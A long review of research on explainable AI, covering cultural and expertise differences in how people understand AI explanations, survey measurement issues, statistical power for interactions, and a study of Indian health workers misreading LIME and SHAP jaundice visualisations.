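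Lavelle considers the terms "individualist" and "collectivist" too broad to generate useful hypotheses, although they track general trends. For example, Chinese and Iranian families both count as collectivist because they value harmony at home, but the label doesn't help predict how parents maintain it. Chinese parents typically discipline a disobedient child, while Iranian mothers often ignore the misbehaviour and stay silent.

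The labels can also be out of date. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), researchers gave three leading AI systems personal dilemmas from users in ten countries and compared the advice with local survey data. The systems generally gave more individualist advice than local values would predict. The exception was Japan, where the systems treated users as more group-oriented than surveys show them to be. A developer who asks a language model to adapt explanations for Japanese users might get text based on a stereotype.

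Even an accurate national average describes individuals poorly. Suppose, as an invented example, that Koreans' preference for contextual explanations is half a standard deviation stronger than Americans', with the same spread in both countries. About 31% of Americans would prefer context more strongly than the average Korean. A system that chose explanations by country would give a large minority of people the kind they like less.

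People may also switch between styles of explanation. A Lumen Learning psychology textbook describes an experiment in which researchers showed either Chinese or American images to Hong Kong high school students who knew both Chinese and Western culture. Those who saw Chinese images explained a fish's behaviour by outside causes more often than those who saw American ones. Many experiments using brief reminders like these have failed when repeated, so this result needs caution. If it is right, the language or setting of a user study could change which explanation the same person prefers.

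### Peters and Carman's prediction

Peters and Carman distinguish internalist explanations, which cite an agent's inner states, from externalist ones, which cite rules, roles or circumstances. The Conversation's *Understanding AI outputs* illustrates the difference with a driver who stops at a red light. The internalist explanation is that she believes the light is red and wants to obey the law. The externalist explanation is that the light is red and the law requires drivers to stop.

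Peters and Carman argue that explanations of AI for lay people are mostly internalist. Some refer to what a system "thinks" or "knows", and others cite factors inside the model that determined its output. They predict that many people in collectivist cultures, which by one estimate include 70% of the world's population, may prefer or even need externalist explanations. They accept that programmers need to know about a system's internals to fix it.

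One of their examples comes from Wiski, a learning platform that recommends exercises. The internalist explanation is "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" Their externalist alternative is "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise!"

Besides changing the type of explanation, the alternative adds that the recommendation comes from other users' records, which is useful to know in any culture. If Indian students preferred it, they might just like the extra information. Another of Peters and Carman's pairs is a fairer test. In one version, a program called ShapeBot "knows" what a drawing shows because it "realizes" certain facts about it. In the other, it classifies the drawing because that is its task when presented with those facts. Both versions can mention the same facts, so a difference in people's responses would more plausibly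 come from the framing.

The psychology also supports the prediction less directly than it appears to. Miller mainly contrasted lasting character traits with context, whereas an internalist explanation can cite any inner state, including a passing belief. The Indian adult who explained the motorcycle accident mentioned that the lawyer might have been nervous or confused, which is an inner state but not a judgement of character. People who rarely blame someone's personality might therefore not object to hearing what an AI "thinks".

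Many technical explanations do not fit easily into either category. In the invented loan refusal at the start of this report, the list of weights showed that late payments had lowered the applicant's score. Peters and Carman would count the weights as internalist because they describe how the model reached its decision. An applicant could just as well read the list as externalist, since it concerns her payments and loans and attributes no thoughts to the model. Researchers would need to check how participants understand such a list before testing the prediction.

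In their appendix, Peters and Carman list further differences that might matter. In one study they cite, Koreans wanted more contextual information than Americans when explaining behaviour. In other research, Western participants preferred direct advice such as "Drink water", while East Asian participants preferred a hint that drinking water may relieve headaches. The first finding suggests a longer explanation with more background, and the second suggests a less explicit one, which could make it harder to predict what the AI will do.

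People may also differ in how much their beliefs about causes affect their decisions. *Not That Important Why You Did It* reports studies in which beliefs about the cause of a crime influenced European Americans' predictions about the offender's return to society more than they influenced the predictions of Asians and Asian Americans. If this extends to AI, two groups could understand and like an explanation equally but differ in how much they act on it.

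Peters and Carman acknowledged that they had no data on how people in different cultures respond to internalist and externalist explanations, and warned that their categories could stereotype users. They suggested that researchers could instead ask more broadly which explanations satisfy people from different backgrounds, and whether the answer depends on the application. No experiment since then appears to have given people in several cultures matched AI explanations of both kinds.

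### Studies of AI in several countries

The closest test compares Germany and South Korea. In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu had 297 people evaluate ExplainitAI, a chatbot built on GPT-4. They set quotas for the makeup of each country's sample and varied the topic and the contextual information given with the chatbot's answers. Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, reported better experiences with it and were more likely to see AI as an opportunity. Overall, participants trusted it less on contested subjects such as migration than on health or entertainment.

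The higher average trust could mean that Koreans trust the chatbot more regardless of what information accompanies its answers. The interaction between country, topic and type of explanation is more relevant, because it is some evidence that results from one country may not generalize to the other.

Interactions are difficult to measure with a sample of this size. In the simplest version of the study, with two countries, two kinds of explanation and about 74 people in each of the four groups, the difference between the explanation's effects in the two countries would have a standard error of about 0.23 standard deviations. The difference would have to be about 0.65 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and that is large by the standards of *Many Labs 2*. Adding several topics makes the patterns even harder to estimate, so researchers should repeat the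 result before designers rely on it.

Said and colleagues measured trust, experience and attitudes but not understanding, and trust is a poor substitute for understanding. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that comprehension and trust were inversely related when people saw charts explaining biased models. This is reasonable, because someone who understands that a model is biased has a reason to distrust it. The Koreans' higher trust in ExplainitAI therefore does not show whether they understood it better or worse than the Germans did.

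In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the US, China, Germany and Australia to make a series of choices between AI systems that followed different ethical principles. They used these choices to estimate how much weight people put on each of 11 principles in medical, financial and educational settings. Transparency, which in their scheme includes explainability, was among the three most valued overall, but preferences varied by country and setting.

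Participants did not see any explanations, so the experiment measured how much they valued transparency in principle. A person can value it highly and still be unable to follow a chart of weighted factors. The Chinese participants also came from a different survey panel, so recruitment may account for some of the difference between countries. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. Differences within countries may therefore matter at least as much as those between them.

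Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024) examined how individuals' preferences for AI explanations relate to their cognitive style and social background. Measuring each person's cognitive style avoids having to infer it from nationality, as comparisons between countries do. But they again measured preference, and people sometimes prefer explanations that they understand less well.

Worldwide Universities Network's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026) describes a planned experiment in New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia and the Netherlands, with questionnaires on trust and understanding. Including Indonesia would extend this research beyond the usual comparison of the West with East Asia. However, if participants only report whether they understood, the questionnaires will measure perceived rather than actual understanding.

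### Why ratings from two countries may not be comparable

If Koreans rate their understanding of an explanation at 5 out of 7 and Germans rate theirs at 4, the Koreans may have understood more. But they may also be more willing to agree with a statement, or the Korean wording of the question may set a lower standard. People differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale. They also tend to judge themselves against those around them, so someone surrounded by programmers may rate herself lower than someone with the same knowledge whose friends rarely use computers.

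Statisticians describe the problem by modeling a person's rating as τ + λη plus random error, where η is the person's actual understanding. The intercept τ is the rating expected from someone with no understanding, and the loading λ is how much the rating rises with each point of understanding. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when τ and λ are the same in both countries, so that people with equal understanding give equal ratings on average.

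In this invented example, people in countries P and Q understand two explanations, X and Y, equally well. Understanding runs from 0 to 100. In country P, τ is 1 and λ is 0.05. In country Q, people start higher on the scale but use less of it, so τ is 2.5 and λ is 0.03.

| | Actual understanding in both countries | Average rating in P | Average rating in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation X | 60 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
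| Explanation Y | 40 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Lead of X | 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A researcher who took the ratings at face value would wrongly conclude that people in Q understand both explanations better and that the choice between X and Y matters less to them. The second error would look like an interaction between country and explanation, even though the explanations work the same way in both countries.

Different comparisons need different degrees of invariance. To compare average ratings between countries, as with the Koreans' higher trust in ExplainitAI, researchers need τ and λ to be the same. To compare how much an explanation improves the ratings in each country, they need only the same λ, because τ cancels out when they subtract one rating from another. They can tell whether people in a country rate X or Y higher even if both values differ between countries, as they do in the table, provided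 that people use the scale in the same way for both explanations.

Researchers can test for invariance by asking several questions about the same thing. If people in one country rate one question unusually high compared with the other questions, its τ probably differs there. With a single question, researchers cannot tell a different τ from a real difference in understanding. Asking several questions doesn't help if people in one country rate all of them a point higher. Including some negatively worded questions, such as "I could not tell why the AI chose this", can reveal a general tendency to agree.

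Translation can also change what a question measures. A German translator of "I understand the AI's decision" could use *verstehen*, the ordinary verb for understanding, or *nachvollziehen*, which means following someone's reasoning and often suggests finding it reasonable. A participant who understood why an AI had refused a loan but thought the refusal unfair might agree with the first version and disagree with the second. Translating the question back into English would not reliably reveal the problem, since both verbs can come back as "understand".

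A correct translation can still miss what people associate with a word. Lavelle reports that most studies of parenting styles were designed at North American universities and overlook the link East Asians make between strictness and love for the child. The Chinese word *guan*, which describes how parents treat their children, means to govern, but also to care for or love. A questionnaire that records only how strict Chinese parents are would miss the affection their strictness can express.

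People also mean different things by the same words about AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, cite discussions in which people in several countries agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took this to mean the quality of the output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation. In the paper's own analysis of 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers from 75 countries, 49% wanted AI to be truthful. Some meant that it should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and some that it should present unpopular views. Even people who answer in the same language may therefore be rating different things when they agree that an explanation is "truthful" or "clear".

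Counting correct predictions avoids the problems with rating scales. If 70% of Koreans and 60% of Germans correctly predict what an AI will do, the gap can't be due to a habit of agreeing or a reluctance to use the ends of a scale. The task must still be translated accurately, and people must be willing to accept its premises.

The psychologist Alexander Luria found that this willingness depends on schooling. He told villagers in Central Asia that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had never been there and suggested asking someone who had. Nisbett and Norenzayan explain that such people can reason logically but are reluctant to reason from premises they have no personal knowledge of. In later studies, two or three years of Western-style schooling were enough to improve people's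 answers.

In forward simulation, people similarly have to respond to an invented applicant and an explanation from a system they have never used as if both were real. Someone with little schooling might understand a real loan refusal and still do badly on the test. Researchers could reduce this risk by using cases from participants' own lives and giving them practice rounds, as Baer and colleagues did with their curves.

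## AI students and crowd workers judging the same explanations

Expertise is easier to study than culture in one respect, because researchers can recruit experts and non-experts in the same country and show them identical explanations in the same language. Translation then cannot account for any difference in their answers. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Who in XAI* with American students on an AI course and American crowd workers who reported no knowledge of AI.

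### Three robots that made the same moves

Participants imagined they were space explorers trapped in a protective dome on another planet. Their food was in a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and they depended on robots they could watch but not control. They saw six videos of three robots, which sometimes reached the supplies and sometimes failed. The robots made the same moves and differed only in the text beside them.

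The "reasons robot" gave a reason for each move, such as being unable to get through the boulders and having to wait patiently for a gap. The "actions robot" only stated the action, for example "I will stand still". The "numbers robot" gave five long decimals that nobody explained to participants.

The decimals were Q-values, which estimate how much reward each possible action will eventually bring. The algorithm that controlled all three robots had learned these estimates and always chose the action with the highest one. In one scene the highest number was 2.07, for action 4, and the robot stood still. The justifications came from a separate network, much like the one Ehsan and Riedl built for *Frogger*, so the text that sounded most like an explanation was the least connected to how the robot chose its moves.

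The 96 students were undergraduates at a large public research university. They had already taken exams on the kind of algorithm that controlled the robots, and they had to pass a knowledge test to take part. The 83 crowd workers came from MTurk and had to report having no knowledge of programming or AI. All participants were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education.

After watching the videos, participants ranked the three robots, with no ties, on five questions: how understandable they found the explanations, how confident they were that the robot could do its task, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing they would be to give it a second chance after a failure. They also explained each ranking in writing.

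### How the two groups ranked the robots

Both groups ranked the reasons robot highest overall. When Ehsan and colleagues pooled the participants, the reasons robot's odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the actions robot, and the actions robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the numbers robot. The students preferred the reasons robot to both others on every question. The crowd workers clearly preferred it to the actions robot only on friendliness. On intelligence, they had no detectable preference among the three.

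The groups differed over the other two robots. The crowd workers' odds of giving the actions robot a higher rank were 1.99 times the students' odds, while the students' odds of giving the numbers robot a higher rank were 2.15 times the crowd workers'. For example, if a third of the students ranked a robot first, their odds of doing so would be 1 to 2. Doubling those odds gives 1 to 1, which would mean that half of the crowd workers ranked it first.

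| Question | Actions robot: crowd workers' odds relative to students' | Numbers robot: students' odds relative to crowd workers' |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.09 | 8.77 |
| Confidence | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| Second chance | 1.97 | 2.67 |
| Friendliness | 2.83 | 2.29 (could be chance) |
| Intelligence | 1.96 | 1.55 (could be chance) |
| All five | 1.99 | 2.15 |

The two columns show largely the same finding. Ties weren't allowed, so one robot could move up only if another moved down. Both groups ranked the reasons robot about equally, so if the actions robot ranked higher among crowd workers than among AI students, the numbers robot had to rank lower by about as much.

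The gap was widest on understandability, but even the students found the actions robot's bare statements more understandable than the numbers. The students rated the numbers robot above the actions robot only on intelligence. A designer choosing among all three explanations would have picked the reasons robot after testing either group. The choice of group would have mattered to a designer deciding between the actions robot and the numbers robot, because the students were about equally confident in the two, while the crowd workers were clearly more confident in the actions robot.

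### Why people trusted numbers they could not interpret

Many students took the numbers as proof that an algorithm was at work. One wrote that "under-the-hood math" made the robot more trustworthy. Another did not understand the robot's method but could see that it was calculating something. This student saw no sign of decision-making in the actions robot, although the same algorithm controlled both. Students also expected the numbers to help them find faults. "As an engineer, I want to fix things", one explained, adding that numbers, unlike language, are concrete and objective.

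Some crowd workers trusted the numbers because they were baffling. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and thought words left more room for subjectivity. The crowd workers also used the bare statements in a way Ehsan and colleagues had not intended, to check that the robot's actions matched the text. One person took this match as a sign that "nothing crazy is going on".

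Ehsan and colleagues describe both groups as having "unwarranted faith in numbers". That seems right for people who inferred intelligence from their own confusion, but a little harsh on some of the students. A Q-value doesn't show why the algorithm expects an action to turn out well, so it is of limited use for finding faults. But a few students worked out that the robot would take whichever action had the highest number. Anyone who knew that, and which number stood for which action, could have predicted every move. On a forward simulation test, the numbers might have been an excellent explanation for those few students and useless to almost everybody else. Ehsan and colleagues never asked participants to predict a move, so the rankings record which explanations people found understandable without testing what they understood.

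The researchers also could not randomly assign people to know about AI. The students had chosen the course, came from one university and may have used AI more in daily life, and any of these could explain part of the difference. The groups ranked the robots differently whatever the cause, so this matters less for deciding whether crowd workers can stand in for AI students than for predicting how a training course would affect crowd workers. The students were also still learning, so experienced engineers might be more sceptical of unexplained numbers, or might actually know how to use them.

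### A search for differences among ordinary users

Ehsan and colleagues deliberately compared people at opposite extremes. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, looked for differences among ordinary users and found very few.

Their 149 participants, aged 18 to 67, imagined working for a social media company with an AI that flagged toxic comments. The explanations came from LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each word contributed to the AI's verdict. In one comment complaining that nobody could use the word "bastard" any more, that word had a weight of 0.83 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants spent 20 minutes reviewing comments and could correct both the verdicts and the weights. They then rated their trust and understanding and answered 12 questions about the system, worth up to 15 points.

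Nimmo and colleagues tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted the results. Only age and openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas) were related to actual understanding. Someone 30 years older scored about two points lower on average. Some questions were about the interface, so part of this gap may reflect difficulty with the software. More open people also scored lower, but Nimmo and colleagues suspected that their short personality questionnaire had measured openness badly. Ratings of understanding were almost unrelated to actual understanding, with a correlation of 0.014.

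They concluded that lay users "may be more similar to each other than different" and questioned whether it is worth tailoring explanations to individuals. But these participants were already similar in ways that matter here. All were fluent in English and lived in countries where most people speak it. On a scale of experience with AI from 0 to 10, 95% were between 1 and 4 and nobody was above 6.

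Experience did not significantly predict test scores. For each additional point of experience, the predicted score fell by 0.13 points (standard error 0.231), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.58 points to a gain of 0.32. Over the three points of experience that separate most participants, that interval becomes a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.0. If the relationship is linear, the data rule out a large advantage for people with slightly more experience. No professional AI developers took part, so the data provide no evidence about them.

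The null result also concerns only average scores. Because everyone saw the same type of explanation and nobody worked without one, the study could not show whether an explanation's effect differed between groups (an interaction). Experienced and inexperienced people could have scored the same on this test and still have needed different explanations.

### Why interactions need such large samples

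Suppose *N* people take part in an experiment, half of them experts. Half of each group sees explanation X and half sees Y, so there are four sets of *N*/4 people. If individual scores have standard deviation σ, the average of *n* scores has variance σ²/*n*. When we subtract one average from another, their variances add.

We find the average lead of X by comparing the *N*/2 people who saw X with the *N*/2 who saw Y. The variance of this difference is σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2) = 4σ²/*N*, and its square root, the standard error, is 2σ/√*N*.

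The interaction is X's lead among experts minus its lead among non-experts. It uses all four averages, each from only *N*/4 people, so its variance is 4 × σ²/(*N*/4) = 16σ²/*N*. Its standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice that of X's overall lead across all *N* people.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. An interaction as large as the average lead therefore needs four times the sample, and one half as large needs 16 times. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. In numbers:

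| What researchers want to detect | Lead of X among experts, in standard deviations | Lead of X among non-experts | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average lead of 0.5 | any | any | about 125 |
| An interaction of 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | about 500 |
| An interaction of 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | about 2,000 |

Experiments need fewer people when everyone sees both explanations, because each person serves as their own comparison. But the difference in effect between AI students and crowd workers still has twice the standard error of the average effect across both groups.

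These figures are discouraging, but the interactions that need the largest samples are also the least harmful to miss. In both interaction rows of the table, X is better for everyone. If X's average lead is *m* and the lead differs by *d* between the groups, it is *m* + *d*/2 in one group and *m* − *d*/2 in the other. Y is better for the second group only if *d* is more than twice *m*. In a balanced experiment, the standard error of *d* is also twice that of *m*, so an experiment that can reliably detect X's average lead can detect an interaction that reverses the lead in one group at least as reliably.

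The experiment does need equal numbers of experts and non-experts. If only one participant in ten is an expert, it takes 2.8 times as many people to estimate the interaction with the same precision. Most user studies recruit few experts or none.

Very small studies can miss a difference between groups, even when the groups respond in opposite ways. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 professional controllers, with an average of 15 years of experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. An AI proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. One display showed only its solution, and another added heat maps of the alternative routes it had explored. The heat maps reduced mental workload, as measured by brain activity, and made controllers more willing to use the system.

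Cartocci and colleagues report that both effects held regardless of expertise. But with 21 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two groups' average responses to the heat maps only if that difference was at least about 1.3 standard deviations, and few differences in psychology are that large. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that controllers benefit from the heat maps, but almost none about whether professionals and students benefit equally.

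### Medical students and the public

A person can be an expert in medicine without knowing anything about AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* therefore recommends that researchers separately report participants' knowledge of AI, the subject and data analysis.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of medical training by running the same experiment with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students at UK universities. Participants read about fictitious patients and saw the QCancer algorithm's estimate of each patient's risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Very few people in either group had ever used a medical AI tool.

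The explanations listed the six factors that had affected the risk most. Some came from SHAP, which averages a factor's effect over many combinations of the other factors. The rest came from Occlusion-1, a simpler method that changes one factor at a time to a healthy patient's value and recalculates the risk. Everyone saw SHAP as a chart and Occlusion-1 as either a chart or text.

One fictitious patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker who had difficulty swallowing and a risk of 31.9%. According to Occlusion-1, her risk would have been 30.8 percentage points lower if she could swallow normally and 28.7 points lower if she were 40. The six figures in her explanation add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her risk, because the factors reinforce one another. It is therefore a mistake to read each figure as a share of her total risk.

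Rago and colleagues checked for this by asking people to choose the correct definition of the percentages from four options, one of which was the mistaken "share of the risk" reading. The odds they report correspond to about 32% correct for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 among the public, and 24% and 39% among the medical students. Only the 39% was reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing. Most people in both groups could name the most important factor, but most did not know what the percentages meant.

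The public and the medical students seemed to differ in their ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated Occlusion-1 about 1.06 points more understandable as text than as a chart (95% interval 0.19 to 1.94), while the medical students rated the text 0.09 points lower than the chart (−0.97 to 0.79). These ratings are not enough to conclude that patients need text and doctors don't.

But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other does not show that the groups differ. The difference between the two effects (the interaction) is 1.06 − (−0.09) = 1.15 points. Combining the uncertainty of the two estimates gives an interval from about −0.1 to 2.4, so the difference could be large or zero. The medical students also scored better than the public on the definition of Occlusion-1, but their score is too uncertain to distinguish from the public's.

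Knowledge of a subject can still affect which explanations people like. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, 135 of the 698 American participants justified their preferences by mentioning particular factors, such as income for a loan or browsing history for a film recommendation. They favoured explanations that cited factors they already believed were important. Such comments were least common for medical diagnoses, where lay people have fewer beliefs about which factors matter. But a doctor might well judge a medical explanation by whether it cited the factors she would have cited herself.

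### Liking an explanation, understanding it and acting on it

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, measured both ratings and correct answers, so their experiment is more informative about expertise than rankings alone. They recruited 410 human resources managers in Germany and grouped them by their self-rated knowledge of AI. The managers saw a dashboard on which an AI ranked job applicants, then saw it again with one of three additions: the important factors, a "what if?" explanation of what would change the result, or the general criteria for the ranking. Each time, they rated the dashboard and judged five statements about it, with "you can't tell" as a possible answer.

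Average ratings rose with all three additions. The number of correct answers mostly did not:

| Explanation added | Low self-rated knowledge | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important factors | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| "What if?" | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

The ranking criteria had the most troubling effect. Managers with medium knowledge rated the dashboard about half a point higher when it included the criteria, but they answered fewer questions correctly. The other two groups also answered fewer correctly. A company that asked its managers only whether they liked the criteria would have kept an explanation that made them worse at reading the dashboard.

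The list of important factors is the best evidence in these studies that expertise changes how much an explanation helps people understand. It produced a large improvement among managers who rated their own knowledge highly and no clear change among the others. Part of that improvement is probably due to chance differences in who was in the group. All the managers started with the same plain dashboard, but this group scored lower on it than the other two high-knowledge groups, which scored 2.29 and 2.48. If it had started at their average, its gain would have been about 1.0 instead of 1.4, which is still substantial.

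It is less clear that these managers were experts. In all three versions of the experiment, managers who rated their knowledge as high gave fewer correct answers on the plain dashboard than those who rated it as low. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that the managers with high self-ratings were overconfident. Ehsan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their students' knowledge.

Kalff and Simbeck also report that the higher ratings were statistically significant only among managers with medium or high knowledge. Ratings in the low-knowledge group rose only slightly less, and that group was the smallest, with about 30 people per explanation, so this is only weak evidence that novices appreciate explanations less. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, where a language model added text to technical charts, perceived understanding instead rose most among the people who had seen the fewest such charts.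 Novices may prefer written text to another panel on a dashboard, but neither experiment tested that.

A larger experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, measured how people used explanations. Orson Xu of Columbia University and his colleagues had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from images with an AI's help. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI gave a prediction with either a confidence level or one of three explanations: similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or a plain-language explanation from a language model.

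*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the plain-language explanations improved lay people's accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, but made them less accurate when it was wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing, whereas wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians. Columbia DBMI describes the effect slightly more cautiously, as fading sharply, but not completely, with clinical training.

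This is strong evidence that testing lay people can lead to wrong conclusions about doctors, and vice versa. If researchers had tested only physicians, they would have missed most of the danger of a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. The lay people and physicians took part in separate experiments, however, so the comparison calls for some caution. The result also doesn't show that the physicians understood the AI better, because a doctor who recognises a harmless mole can reject a wrong diagnosis without knowing anything about how the AI reached it.

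The AI students' higher opinion of unexplained numbers was therefore a difference in what people liked, as was the public's possible preference for text. Medical training protected physicians from bad advice, which is a difference in how people act on explanations. Evidence that experts understand explanations better is much more limited, and comes mainly from one type of explanation and from managers who rated their own expertise. Both the public and the medical students usually failed to choose the right definition of the numbers they were shown, so replacing lay judges with experts would not have been enough to produce an explanation that people understood.

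## Community health workers in India reading AI explanations

Developers are also building diagnostic AI for health workers in rural India. Unlike the medical students who misread SHAP's percentages despite years around charts and computers, many of these workers left school early and have never used a computer.

India has about a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, who bring basic health care to people's homes. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *We Are Tired of Explaining*, describe them as women who work in their own villages after two to four weeks of training. They follow the health of mothers and children, hand out contraceptives and medicines, and advise families on nutrition and vaccination. *More work for ASHAs* (2025), a study in the slums of Varanasi, found that their duties are still growing. The tools developers have in mind for such workers include apps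 that read rapid diagnostic tests, schedule home visits or diagnose a disease from a photograph.

Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) showed 21 Indian health workers a video of an app that used AI to diagnose pneumonia. The workers knew very little about AI, tended to assume it worked like human intelligence, and trusted it highly. Explanations might correct these impressions, but only if the workers can understand them.

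### A yellow doll and two explanations

For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 35 community health workers in western Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states. All were women, aged 30 to 54, with an average of 14 years in the job. Thirteen had completed only middle school, 15 had finished high school and seven had a university degree. Most had smartphones, but none used a computer. By comparison, every participant in the experiment with coloured bands on wavy curves had a degree.

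The workers tried a mock-up, with no AI behind it, of an app for diagnosing jaundice in newborns. In jaundice, a substance called bilirubin builds up in the blood and turns the skin yellow, typically starting at the head and reaching the palms and soles only in severe cases. Each worker photographed a life-size doll that the researchers had coloured yellow, and the app then displayed a diagnosis and two explanations that the researchers had prepared in advance.

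The explanations were simplified versions of LIME and SHAP, which can show how parts of an image influenced a model. The LIME screen placed the original photograph beside a copy in which yellow patches marked the parts of the body that had counted most towards the diagnosis and the rest of the body was grey. The SHAP screen showed the original and three copies, one each for mild, moderate and severe jaundice. On each copy, yellow squares marked evidence for that severity and green squares marked evidence against it. Both screens had a colour bar as a legend.

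Both methods normally use red, but staff at the local organization that recruited the workers warned that red means danger in public health messages. The researchers used yellow instead and also translated the screens into Hindi. Yellow was an unfortunate choice because yellow marks on a picture of a jaundiced baby look a lot like the jaundice itself.

Okolo and colleagues had the workers think aloud while looking at each explanation, then asked them what it meant. They did not rely on ratings of statements such as "The colour bar with the score is easy to interpret", an item listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*.

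A few workers said they understood, but their accounts were far from the intended meaning and changed from one question to the next. One woman said that both pictures on the LIME screen were of the same baby, and later that the baby in the second picture was sicker. The interviews may have caused some of these changes, since people who hear the same question again often conclude that their first answer was wrong.

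### What the workers saw in the pictures

All 35 workers struggled with the explanations, and only one could use a colour bar to interpret the picture beside it. Many read the SHAP copies of the picture as a story. One worker thought the baby had been ill, improved with medicine and then relapsed. When the researchers added confidence levels, she took "95%" for a body temperature in Fahrenheit, until she saw 3% and 2%. When they made the copy for the most likely diagnosis larger than the others, several workers thought the pictures showed children of different ages.

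Many of the health workers also read −0.000010 on the SHAP scale as 10. The researchers had copied the scale from an example in SHAP's documentation, so even someone who read it correctly would have learned nothing about the baby from it.

Other mistakes came from sensible reasoning. When the app diagnosed moderate jaundice, the "moderate" copy had more yellow squares than the "severe" one, because a moderate diagnosis relied on a larger area of the body. Some workers noticed this and suggested that the researchers had mixed up the labels, which is a reasonable suspicion for anyone who thinks the yellow squares show jaundice.

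Most workers misread the marks. A mark was supposed to mean that this part of the picture had moved the app towards its diagnosis, but they took it to mean that this part of the baby had jaundice. When the researchers asked one worker why the baby's foot was not yellow in the explanation, she answered that there was less jaundice in the foot. According to Okolo and colleagues, the correct answer was that the foot's normal colour had pointed to moderate rather than severe jaundice. But if the foot helped the app choose "moderate", it is not obvious why it was unmarked, and an engineer might have got this wrong too.

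In a hypothetical case, a worker visits a baby whose soles have turned yellow, a sign of severe jaundice. Poor light hides the soles in her photograph, so the app reports mild jaundice and its explanation marks only the face. If she reads the explanation correctly, she can see that the app relied on the face and not the feet, so she has good reason to overrule it and send the baby to a doctor. If she mistakes the explanation for a map of the disease, it will seem to show that the feet are healthy, which contradicts what she can see.

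The interviews suggest that a worker might believe the app. When an explanation went against the workers' intuition, they started to doubt their knowledge of jaundice. All of them knew that jaundice affects the whole body, for example, but they lost sight of this whenever the conversation turned to the pictures.

Another worker read the colour bar as a gauge. About three quarters of it was yellow, so she concluded that the baby had jaundice in three parts out of four. But the bar was a legend, which looks the same for every patient. If she relied on it, she would tell every family that their baby had jaundice, even after the baby had recovered.

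Despite their confusion, the workers strongly favoured explanations in the app. They hoped to learn from them and to show families that the diagnosis was not arbitrary. The explanations also reinforced their trust in the app, so a questionnaire about preference or trust would have made the explanations look successful. But one worker, who found both explanations confusing, wanted the researchers to keep them only if health workers could understand them.

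Misunderstandings could also spread from the workers to the families they visit. Sehgal and colleagues let 20 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan try a chatbot designed for practising difficult conversations. Several proposed using it outside training by playing its audio to family members or asking it for clinical information.

### Charts, language, knowledge of AI and deference

The workers' difficulties with colour bars and decimals show that unfamiliar charts caused some of the trouble. Lack of schooling doesn't fully explain the rest. If all 35 workers saw a colour bar, at least six of the seven graduates failed to use it. People with more education also misread explanations, as Rago and colleagues found with medical students and Kalff and Simbeck found with German managers.

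Language probably mattered less here, because the workers rarely read beyond the diagnosis unless the researchers asked them to. The Hindi word for "prediction", *bhavishyavani*, also means "prophecy", and one worker took it to mean that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. Okolo and colleagues present this as a language barrier, but she was closer to the truth than the workers who thought the app could not be wrong. The researchers had chosen the word "prediction" to discourage that belief. Nobody tested the screens in another language, so the interviews cannot show how much difference a better translation would make.

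Most of the workers had never heard of AI, and many compared the app to magic. Only a few guessed that it looked at the colour of the skin. A "contribution to the prediction" is hard to understand without some idea that a program weighs different parts of a photograph. The workers did know about jaundice, so they used that knowledge to interpret the pictures.

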